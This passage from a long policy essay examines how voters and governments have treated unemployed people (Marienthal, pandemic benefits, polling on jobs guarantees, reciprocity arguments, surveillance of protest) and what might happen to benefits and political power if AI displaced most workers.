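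Jahoda and her colleagues found that villagers borrowed about half as many library books in 1931 as in 1929, although the library had abolished its fee. Many cancelled their political newspaper, and the local parties and clubs became much less active. The researchers had expected that free time might benefit the unemployed in some ways, but they judged roughly 70 percent of families to be resigned, meaning that they kept their homes in order and looked after their children but no longer planned for the future. Just under a quarter were unbroken, and the rest had fallen into despair or apathy.

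Villagers judged one another despite their shared misfortune. A person who earned anything while on relief could lose the payment, and anonymous denunciations to the authorities became more common after the factory closed, though many proved unfounded. One man lost his relief after someone reported him for playing the harmonica for money. His offence was to earn a little more than the rules allowed. The informer could hardly have accused him of idleness, because his neighbours knew that no work was available.

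The village is also evidence against Duvenaud's expectation that people with free days would turn to activism. Poverty may explain some of the resignation, since families became more despairing as their incomes fell. The unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month for each adult, counting each child as a fraction of an adult, while the apathetic families had 19. A population on a comfortable income might have more energy for politics.

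The people of Cutral-Có, in Argentina, blocked a highway after their town lost its main employer, and they had a governor who would bargain with them. In Marienthal, the owners had closed the factory during a worldwide depression, and no nearby official could reopen it. Whether people resign themselves or revolt may depend less on free time than on whether they can see anyone able to give them what they want.

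AI could produce the same feeling of helplessness. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes American and British experiments in which people told that AI replaces jobs expressed less trust in democratic institutions. The researchers think that telling people AI's future is still open could counteract this loss of trust.

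### An extra $600 a week

Unemployment in the United States reached nearly 15 percent in April 2020, after governments closed much of the economy to slow COVID-19. Congress added $600 a week to every unemployment payment until the end of July. It also extended benefits to self-employed people and others the system normally excluded, and many states suspended the requirement to look for work.

The supplement was the same for everyone, partly because some states' old computers could not easily calculate a different amount for each worker. Someone who had earned $500 a week and would normally have received $250 in benefits now got $850. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about three-quarters of eligible workers could receive more than their former wages. Several Republican senators objected that this would discourage work, but their proposal to cap benefits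 at previous earnings failed, and the Senate then passed the bill by 96 to 0. Polls that summer generally found that most people favoured continuing the extra payment in some form.

The US response to the Covid-19 pandemic is some of the strongest evidence that people judge claimants less harshly when many lose their jobs at once. The United States places some of the strictest conditions on aid, yet it paid millions of unemployed people more than they had earned at work. It was hard to blame a waiter for losing his job when the government had closed the restaurant, and almost everyone knew someone in the same position.

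Congress still distinguished among jobless people. A single mother who had been out of work since 2018 could receive the one-off $1,200 payment that most adults got, but not the weekly $600, because she had not recently lost a job. Many immigrants without legal status had paid taxes and lost their jobs, but could not claim unemployment benefits.

The benefits became less generous as jobs returned. Congress let the weekly $600 expire and later replaced it with $300, due to end in September 2021. In May 2021, with unemployment at about 6 percent and employers complaining that they could not find staff, Montana's governor announced that the state would leave the programme early and offer a bonus to people who took a job. About half the states, nearly all with Republican governors, ended some or all of the added benefits in June and July.

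Kyle Coombs, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues used bank records to follow workers who had been unemployed in April, comparing states that stopped the benefits in June with states that continued them. By early August, ending the benefits had cut the share of these workers who received any by 35 percentage points and raised the share with jobs by 4.4 points, so only about one in eight of those who lost benefits had found work as a result. On average, people lost $278 a week in benefits and gained $14 a week in earnings.

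Voters' suspicion of the jobless was one reason for the early cuts. Another was that restaurants and shops needed staff, which gave the governors an interest in pushing people back to work, much as southern employers had once wanted poor families kept off relief. That interest would weaken if machines did the work. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* argues more generally that as automation reduces the economic value of labour, governments have less reason to worry that benefits will discourage people from working.

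The pandemic also differed from automation because everyone saw the jobs disappear in the same few weeks. AI may eliminate jobs over many years, one occupation at a time, while employers elsewhere still advertise vacancies. Voters would then judge each group of displaced workers in conditions more like those of 2021 than of April 2020.

### When the neighbours are unemployed too

Being unemployed seems to hurt less where it is common. The economist Andrew Clark reported this in 2003, using surveys that followed the same British people from year to year and asked about psychological distress. Unemployed people were less distressed when more of the people they were compared with were also out of work, even though high regional unemployment makes it harder to find a job. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) explains that the comparison could be with a partner, other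 adults in the household, or people of the same sex in the same region.

Clark's explanation is that unemployment breaks a social norm, which weakens as more people break it. He also found that people whose well-being fell most when they lost their jobs were less likely to stay unemployed. A weaker norm may therefore reduce distress but keep some people out of work longer. A government would object to the longer unemployment only if it wanted their labour.

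Studies of people who pass from unemployment into retirement are further evidence of the norm. In Germany, these people became more satisfied with their lives, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23 percent once people passed their country's early retirement age. The main change was that others no longer expected them to have a job.

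These studies measured how jobless people felt, which is only indirect evidence of how others judged them. An unemployed man may feel less ashamed in a town full of unemployed men while taxpayers in the next town think as badly of him as before. Employed people can also suffer when unemployment rises around them, perhaps because they fear for their own jobs, and that fear may make them less generous toward people without work.

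Chan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how evenly AI displaces people. If nearly everyone stopped working, the expectation to work might lose its force. If AI displaced only some people, those with jobs would probably continue to set the standard, and the rest would fall short of it. Partial displacement is likely to come first and could last for decades.

### Jobs or money

Americans would rather see the government create jobs for people displaced by AI than send them money. Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 people in March 2026 which approach the government should prioritise, and reported the results in *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026).

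| Preferred response to AI job losses | All | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create well-paid jobs | 54% | 57% | 53% | 51% |
| Give people money directly | 17% | 21% | 15% | 13% |
| Do not intervene | 15% | 8% | 17% | 22% |
| Not sure | 14% | 13% | 15% | 15% |

ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) dismisses the poll as a messaging document for the Democratic Party, noting that its last slide identifies which messages about AI win the party support. The poll's choice of questions does warrant caution. It also offered "good-paying jobs" without asking whether the government could create enough of them, and few people would prefer a payment for "basic needs" to a good job. But other surveys also find that a jobs guarantee is popular. Verasight's *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support* (2026) found 65 percent of Americans in favour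 and 23 percent against.

When Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans about a world in which robots and AI did nearly all paid work, respondents still preferred guaranteed jobs to a universal basic income, according to The Bully Pulpit's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. They did so even though the most popular answer on ownership was that every citizen should own an equal share of the machines. People who had voted Democratic in both 2020 and 2024 leaned towards the basic income.

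Workers are more willing to accept money when it is offered to them personally and the amount is large enough. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 people of working age in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, though a fifth said they would stay even if offered 120 percent of it. Some people may therefore support guaranteed jobs because they believe others should work, or because they doubt that a government would ever pay a full salary to someone who didn't.

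Matt Bruenig, discussing the Blue Rose poll in *Labor-saving technologies and the welfare state* (2026), thinks that looking for a special response to AI is a mistake. Americans already move from employment to joblessness more than 60 million times a year. Bruenig would support people who become jobless with generous unemployment benefits and with universal programmes, such as child allowances and health care, that do not depend on having a job. At any time, most Americans are not working, because they are children, retired or caring for someone, among other reasons.

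This is a good answer to the claim that nobody knows how to support a population without jobs, but it is less reassuring about what voters will accept. The public excuses children and pensioners from work because of their age, and it has not excused healthy 35-year-olds. Universal programmes might avoid the problem by paying people regardless of whether they are thought to deserve it, as Alaska's dividend largely does, but voters would first have to approve them.

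The Blue Rose deck suggests that willingness to work might become a new line between deserving and undeserving claimants. Its sample campaign message promises health care with "no questions asked" to people who lose their jobs to AI, but protects their homes only "as long as you're willing to work". A jobs guarantee would make this distinction easy to enforce, because anyone who turned down the guaranteed job would seem to have chosen unemployment. Displaced workers who accepted would look deserving, and the remaining claimants could face harsher judgment than they do now.

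Past work and citizenship would give voters other grounds for excluding people. Congress used both to exclude people in 2020, despite the shared emergency, and Kuwait has shown that a state can also narrow who counts as a citizen. The evidence so far suggests that shared misfortune makes people judge others less harshly when they clearly had no choice, for about as long as that remains clear. It does much less for those who were already outside the group.

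### Does anyone owe work in return?

Voters who want claimants to work may be expressing a defensible principle as well as suspicion. The philosopher Stuart White argues in *The Civic Minimum* (2003) that people who willingly share in what others produce owe a reasonable contribution in return if they are able to make one. On this view, a healthy adult who takes a basic income and does nothing treats other people's labour as a free resource. The liberal philosopher John Rawls similarly thought that people who surf all day off Malibu should find a way to support themselves.

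The principle allows for unpaid contributions. Raising a child or nursing a parent benefits others, and White counts some care work as a contribution. Jacobs's survey suggests that many people would contribute without being paid for it. If they received an income but could no longer do their jobs, 57 percent of those who valued their work for its own sake said they would volunteer or care for someone. But 79 percent of those who worked mainly for the money said they would turn to leisure or travel.

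The simplest reply is that nobody can owe work that does not exist. Suppose a village has ten adults and six jobs. Requiring all ten to apply still leaves four without work, and those four have broken no obligation. White's own argument supports this, because he holds people to the duty only if society has given them a fair opportunity to contribute.

In *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991), the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs treats scarce jobs as valuable assets, much like land. People who hold these jobs enjoy a privilege that others cannot share, so he would tax part of their wages and distribute the money equally. On this view, even a surfer who does not want a job has a claim to the money, because he leaves his share of the available work to someone else.

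A defender of reciprocity can answer that the village should divide its six jobs among ten people, so that each works 60 percent of full-time hours. This answer is strong when the work is easy to share, but weaker if the remaining jobs are for surgeons and engineers, because an unemployed driver cannot do those jobs two days a week. The state could also create jobs, but the duty is to benefit others, and a person paid to do something useless has not repaid anyone. Gulf governments have long used public jobs partly to give citizens money, and such payments are not an exchange even if they are called salaries.

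Automation also changes who might be exploited. If a machine grows the food, a claimant who eats it takes some of the owner's income but no farmworker's labour. An owner who inherited the machine may not work either, and anyone applying the principle of reciprocity consistently would have to ask what that owner contributes. The people who built the machine have a better claim to a return, though it is hard to see why their descendants would have one indefinitely.

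The duty to work would weaken as jobs disappeared, but officials might keep enforcing it long after that. British claimants already have to accept jobs that require a long commute. As long as one employer within reach was still advertising a job, an official could tell a hundred applicants to keep trying.

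## What changes if the claimants are the majority

In most of the cases described so far, claimants were a minority, and people with jobs paid for their benefits. If AI took most jobs, claimants would outnumber taxpayers. The claimants could win any election in which they voted together, but each remaining taxpayer would have much more to gain from cutting benefits.

### The gain from a cut

Suppose 10 people in a group of 100 live on benefits and the other 90 share the cost equally. Cutting each recipient's benefits by $1,000 saves $10,000, or $111 for each of the 90. If 60 people live on benefits, the same cut saves each of the other 40 $1,500.

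| Claimants | Payers | Loss to each claimant | Saving to each payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | $1,000 | $111 |
| 30 | 70 | $1,000 | $429 |
| 50 | 50 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 60 | 40 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| 90 | 10 | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| 99 | 1 | $1,000 | $99,000 |

Once claimants are more than half the population, each payer gains more from a cut than each claimant loses. Small groups are also easier to organise, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965, because members of a large group tend to leave the effort to others. The single payer in the last row could spend $49,500 on lobbyists and still have a large net gain. All 99 claimants would have to give $500 each to match that.

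These sums assume that claimants and payers are different people, but today they are often the same people. Reason's *Americans Grow Increasingly Dependent on Government Payments* reports that government payments made up 18 percent of Americans' personal income in 2022, more than double the share in 1970. These payments supplied at least a quarter of personal income in 53 percent of counties, up from less than 1 percent. Ageing was the main cause, so many who pay for these benefits expect to receive them later.

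The article warns that people find it hard to refuse politicians whose payments they depend on, but it also describes politicians trying to please the recipients. Donald Trump promised not to cut "even a single penny" from Social Security (the public pension) or Medicare (health insurance for the old).

The politics would change again if the owners of machines, rather than workers, paid for benefits. A nurse can complain that she gets up at six to support a neighbour who does not work, but an owner who lives on income from machines has a weaker complaint. Taxing that income also would not discourage anyone from taking a job. But the owners might be very few, as in the last rows of the table, and they could move their money or machines abroad. If they also ran the software the government used, they could threaten to switch it off, as train drivers can threaten to stop the trains.

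A government could avoid depending on private owners by owning the machines itself, as Alaska owns the shares in its Permanent Fund. But it would still have other uses for the income, and Alaska's legislators have often chosen other uses over a larger dividend.

### How much votes are worth without wealth

A majority of votes would not help claimants much if governments followed the wishes of the rich. The political scientist Martin Gilens tested this for the United States in *Affluence and Influence* (2012). He compared how people at different incomes answered about 1,800 survey questions on proposed policy changes with what the government later did. When well-off people disagreed with the rest, their preferences predicted the outcome, while those of poor and middle-income people had almost no effect. Researchers who repeated the exercise in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden also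 found a bias towards the well-off.

Critics reply that middle-income and rich people agree on most questions, so the middle usually gets what it wants anyway. Gilens's method also gives every proposal the same weight, whether or not voters care about it.

Benefits are a harder test, because rich and poor disagree about them more than about most things. Schakel (2020), in *Representing the rich*, compared opinion on unemployment benefits, pensions and health care in 20 democracies with later changes in how generous the rules were. He did not rely on total spending, which rises in a recession even if each claimant gets less. Governments responded to public opinion overall, but while the views of the wealthiest people had a statistically significant influence on later changes, those of the poorest did not.

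Elkjær and Iversen (2022), in *The Democratic State and Redistribution*, reach a more favourable view by asking who gained from policy instead of whose opinions prevailed. In 17 rich democracies between 1980 and 2019, the poorest fifth's share of national income before taxes and most benefits fell by 19 percent on average, while the richest 1 percent's share rose by 36 percent. Governments made up for much of this. After taxes, benefits and public services, the incomes of the poorest and middle fifths in Europe grew nearly as fast as the average. In the United States, the economy grew by 77 percent between 1980 and 2016, but incomes grew by 56 percent for the middle fifth and 33 percent for the poorest fifth.

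Elkjær and Iversen attribute the European result to the middle class, which almost any majority has to include. Middle-class voters tax the rich and spend the money mainly on themselves. The poor benefit because they use the same schools and hospitals, and because middle-class people want protection in case they become poor. This is compatible with Schakel's result, since poor people can gain from policies that their own opinions did not affect. But those gains are secure only as long as the middle class wants the same things.

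In its simplest form, the theory says:

middle-class income after tax = middle-class earnings + *t* × income of the rich

Here *t* is the tax rate that raises the most money. Above it, the rich hide or move so much income that revenue falls. Suppose the middle class earns 40, the rich receive 200 and *t* is 30 percent. The middle class has its own 40 plus 60 in tax from the rich, or 100 in total. If machines take over its work and the 40 goes to the rich, the middle class gets 30 percent of 240, which is 72. It would get back to 100 only if the income of the rich rose to about 333.

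The formula does not require the middle class to work, so a jobless majority could live well in a rich enough economy. It would still need majority rule and a tax that owners could not escape. Elkjær and Iversen suspect that the United States lacks majority rule, because its institutions give conservative rural areas extra weight and make new laws easy to block. They also point to business lobbying and to racial divisions that weaken support for the poor. If American companies continue to lead in AI, much of the income from it will go to owners in the country where voters have done the least to spread the gains from past growth.

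Most of the middle-class voters in this study had jobs, so their votes may not have been their only protection. But unions weakened over the period while support for the bottom fifth rose, which makes labour leverage a less likely explanation for the result.

### What people learn from their benefits

A majority of claimants can win elections only if enough of them vote, and some benefits seem to discourage voting. In the 1990s the political scientist Joe Soss interviewed about 50 people at length in a Midwestern city. Half received AFDC, the former aid programme for poor families, and half received disability insurance, which they had earned by paying contributions at work.

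The AFDC mothers had to attend frequent reviews with caseworkers who could cut their aid. They learned that complaining was useless and might be dangerous, and many assumed that the rest of government worked the same way. People on disability insurance dealt with their office less often, usually made contact themselves, and found that staff responded. Soss found in national survey data that AFDC recipients voted less than otherwise similar people, while disability recipients did not.

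The mothers who occupied casinos in Las Vegas had also received AFDC, but they belonged to an organisation that taught them their rights and went with them to the welfare office. That movement had ended about 20 years before Soss did his interviews.

Social Security had the opposite effect on old people, according to Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003). In the 1950s older Americans were no more politically active than younger ones. As the pension grew, it gave them money and free time to take part in politics, and a benefit to defend. It also gave parties and lobby groups a reason to recruit them. Richer people are usually more active in politics, but Campbell found that pensioners on lower incomes, who relied most on Social Security, were especially active in defending it. In May 1981 President Reagan proposed cutting pensions for people who retired early. Old people protested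 in large numbers, and within days the Senate voted 96 to 0 against the idea.

The pension cannot be the only reason old Americans organised, because many did so before they had it. In the 1930s about two million people joined clubs that supported a plan by Francis Townsend, a doctor, to pay $200 a month to everyone over 60 who stopped working.

Still, the two studies together suggest that the kind of benefit people receive when they lose their jobs will affect how well they can defend it later. If millions of displaced workers had to prove their poverty every few months to an official who could stop their money, many might learn to keep quiet. A universal benefit would avoid this, though it would not by itself give them an organisation.

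### Objections to the forecast

Some people who expect AI to deprive most of humanity of power doubt that taxes have much to do with it. They think people are protected mainly by what they could do if a government mistreated them, such as strike, riot or vote it out. In 2012 Mitt Romney, then running for president, told donors that 47 percent of Americans paid no income tax, depended on the government and would vote for his opponent regardless. Many of the people he meant paid other taxes, but few could have influenced Congress by refusing to. They kept their votes and most of their benefits anyway. The cases of British pensioners and Alaskans also support this objection. But the objection doesn't make the forecast much milder, because automation would also take away the ability to strike.

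Bruenig argues that ordinary welfare policy can deal with the loss of income, although he thinks other effects of AI, such as those on education and friendship, are harder to plan for. Most Americans are already not working at any given time, which supports his case.

But many of those Americans live on a relative's wages, so public budgets do not have to support them. In a population of 100, suppose 50 people work, 30 live on those workers' wages and 20 live on benefits. If 40 of the workers lose their jobs, about 24 relatives lose their support too. The number who need benefits rises from 20 to 84, with only 10 workers left. Bruenig is probably right that governments know how to pay benefits to 84 people, but they would have to fund those benefits in a new way, and someone would have to make them do it.

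Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would still receive the income from AI because they would own it. Even if AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax away more than half and give the money to people. He thinks the more likely danger is that a few owners, executives and officials would hold nearly all the power. He considers extreme concentration of power, or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what its users want, about ten times more likely than every human losing power while AI does what its users want.

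This is a strong objection to the idea that nobody would be in charge, but it gives claimants little reassurance. Davidson accepts that states would have less reason to serve citizens whose work had lost its value. Claimants are no better off being ignored by a billionaire than by a machine, except that a court or a parliament may still be able to make the billionaire pay.

Davidson also expects the change to be slow enough for people to notice and respond, perhaps with AI systems that represent each person's political interests. Such a system could have helped the victims of Robodebt by showing them that thousands of others had received the same kind of letter, but it could not have made the department obey the tribunal rulings that the department ignored. A slow change helps only if people act early, because their leverage would shrink each year.

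In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that people would resist, and that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which AI's effects could reinforce one another but hardly any in which society would push back. He expects two political camps to form, one of people who depend on AI companies for their living and one of people who have lost their work. The second camp would include skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the displaced workers of the past. Countries would probably also differ, with the European Union's stronger social protection reducing the conflict there.

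Jedlička is surely right that many people would resist, and Hollywood writers have already won some protections against AI by striking. But his older examples ended badly for the workers. After English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. After the Captain Swing riots, poor relief became harsher. Resistance makes the future harder to predict, but governments and owners could win.

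People might start to resist long before claimants became a majority. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from 2026, predicts a serious backlash in the United States if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people blame AI. It cites estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each additional point of unemployment. Many of the voters who switch have seen neighbours, children or people like themselves lose jobs but have not lost their own. Claimants could therefore be part of a political majority while most people still worked.

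### Fewer allies and cheaper policing

People with jobs have often helped people without them. When unemployed people blocked a road in La Matanza, Argentina, truck drivers threatened to strike, which helped the protesters win places on a work programme. American unions joined the lawsuits over food aid in 2025, and British workers vote with their parents' pensions in mind. If hardly anyone had a job, claimants could no longer count on allies who were able to strike. Their support would come mainly from one another and from any owners who took their side.

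Claimants might also lose the protection of officials and police who refuse orders. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The government had gathered thousands of police and soldiers, but local leaders and commanders let the crowd pass. Machines that always followed orders could not have refused an order to stop the march.

Software in a benefits office could help or harm claimants. Nebraska's wage databases, for instance, spared many people on Medicaid from having to prove that they worked. An official may overlook a late form out of kindness or treat a claimant worse out of dislike, and software will do neither. The result depends on what the people in charge program it to do, and with fewer officials involved, fewer people could object.

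The best evidence on whether AI can reduce protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases of facial recognition. They matched the purchases to more than 9,000 episodes of unrest reported in the news. After unrest in an area, the local government bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras.

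It is hard to tell whether the cameras worked, because governments buy them where they expect unrest. People are more likely to protest in fine weather, so the researchers compared areas with similar weather and found that those with more facial recognition had less unrest. The companies that sold the technology to the police went on to develop more new software, including products for private customers, so controlling protest also helped the industry grow.

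The areas that bought the most cameras may have strengthened their police in other ways too, and the weather comparison cannot completely rule this out. Chinese police can also arrest protesters more freely than police in most democracies. The study measured unrest, not people's incomes afterwards, so it does not show that governments became less generous once they had less to fear.

A government facing protests can pay the protesters more or make protest harder, and a large claimant population gives it some reason to choose the second. Raising each claimant's benefits by $1,000 costs six times as much with 60 claimants as with 10, whereas the cost of a camera network grows much more slowly. Argentina's security ministry spent at least $1.2 million on surveillance technology in two years. That is about one dollar for each of the 1.27 million people on the main work programme in 2023, though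 the police who use the equipment cost much more. Paying could still be cheaper if the protesters were able to stop something valuable.

### Whether growth would pay for the benefits

Growth from automation does not necessarily make a government's budget easier to balance, even though a richer country could afford to be more generous. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models this for the 27 countries of the European Union. Taxes there take about 37 percent of income from labour but only 20 percent of income from capital, such as profits and rents. When machines take over work, income moves from labour to capital, and governments lose about €17 in tax for every €100 that moves.

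In the main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the market economy and another 2.5 percent in public services such as schools and hospitals. Output grows by about 12 percent, income from capital by 23 percent and wages by just 2.8 percent. The effect on the budget depends mostly on what happens to public services.

| Public services | Growth in services | Change in the deficit, as a share of output |
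|---|---|---|
| Grow with demand | 11.3% | +0.87 points |
| Grow as far as the budget allows | 7.3% | none |
| Stay the same | 0% | −1.54 points |

Governments collect more tax in this scenario, but their revenue grows more slowly than the economy. If people want health care and education to keep pace with their incomes, somebody has to pay higher taxes or fees. Automating public services faster does not solve the problem in most countries, because it shifts still more income from labour to capital.

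The table assumes that spending on pensions and other cash benefits grows as fast as the economy. Bastani and colleagues also considered the effect of raising these benefits only in line with prices or wages. The benefits would then grow by at most 2.8 percent while the economy grew by over 12 percent, and the saving would more than cover the larger deficit. A government could therefore balance its budget without cutting anyone's payment, by letting claimants fall behind as the economy grows. Britain's unemployed fell behind in a similar way after 2010, although their benefits also failed to keep up with prices.

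Foreign ownership makes the problem worse. If investors abroad own all the new machines, and their home countries tax the profits, the European deficit rises by 2.9 points even if public services don't grow. If European countries tax the profits where the machines operate, the deficit rises by 0.2 points if public services don't grow and 0.8 points if they do. For a country that buys its AI from American companies, the right to tax those companies may be worth more than the growth they bring.

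In the model behind all these figures, everyone who loses a job finds another, so there are no new claimants. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that unemployment would add to the pressure. Their starting figures allow a rough calculation of the extreme case in which nobody earns a wage. Out of every €100 of output, workers now receive about €52 before tax and €33 after it. Taxes on labour and capital together raise about €29. A government would need about €62 to replace both the lost take-home pay and the existing revenue, and capital would be the only income left to tax.

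If output stayed the same, the tax on capital would have to rise from 20 to about 62 percent. If output doubled, a rate of 31 percent, which is lower than the current rate on labour, would keep former workers on their old incomes, and the owners would still be much richer than before. The calculation ignores taxes on spending and any income that owners hid, but it suggests that a very productive economy could support a jobless majority at an ordinary tax rate. The rate would have to be much higher for former workers' incomes to grow with the economy.

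### What people would bring with them

A newly jobless majority would start with more political power than most claimants have had. Its members could vote, which people on poor relief in Victorian England generally could not.

Many people would also have savings. About 58 percent of American families owned some shares in 2022, directly or through funds and pension accounts, according to the Federal Reserve. But the richest tenth owned roughly nine-tenths of the total value. A typical family's savings might support it through a few months of protest or pay for a lawyer, but would not replace its wages for life.

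Organisations may matter more, because they could turn many unhappy people into a group that can bargain. Workers who lost their jobs would still know their colleagues, their unions and one another's grievances. Juan Carlos Alderete had been a factory delegate before he organised roadblocks in La Matanza. People who had never had a job would have no such experience, and a union whose members stopped earning would soon run short of dues. The clubs and parties of Marienthal faded within about two years of the factory's closure.

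*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that lasting social settlements come from groups with real power, not from the generosity of the rich. It notes that President Franklin Roosevelt passed the New Deal, his 1930s programme of relief and reform, under pressure from strikes, Townsend's clubs and rivals who promised more. The essay is therefore sceptical of AI companies' published plans, such as OpenAI's proposals for a 32-hour working week and a public wealth fund. Nobody yet has the power to hold the companies to these offers.

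If that is right, people should try to secure an income before they need it, in a form later governments would find hard to change. Alaskans partly did this in 1976, when most of them could expect to go on working. Their constitution protects the Permanent Fund's capital, but not the dividend paid to residents.
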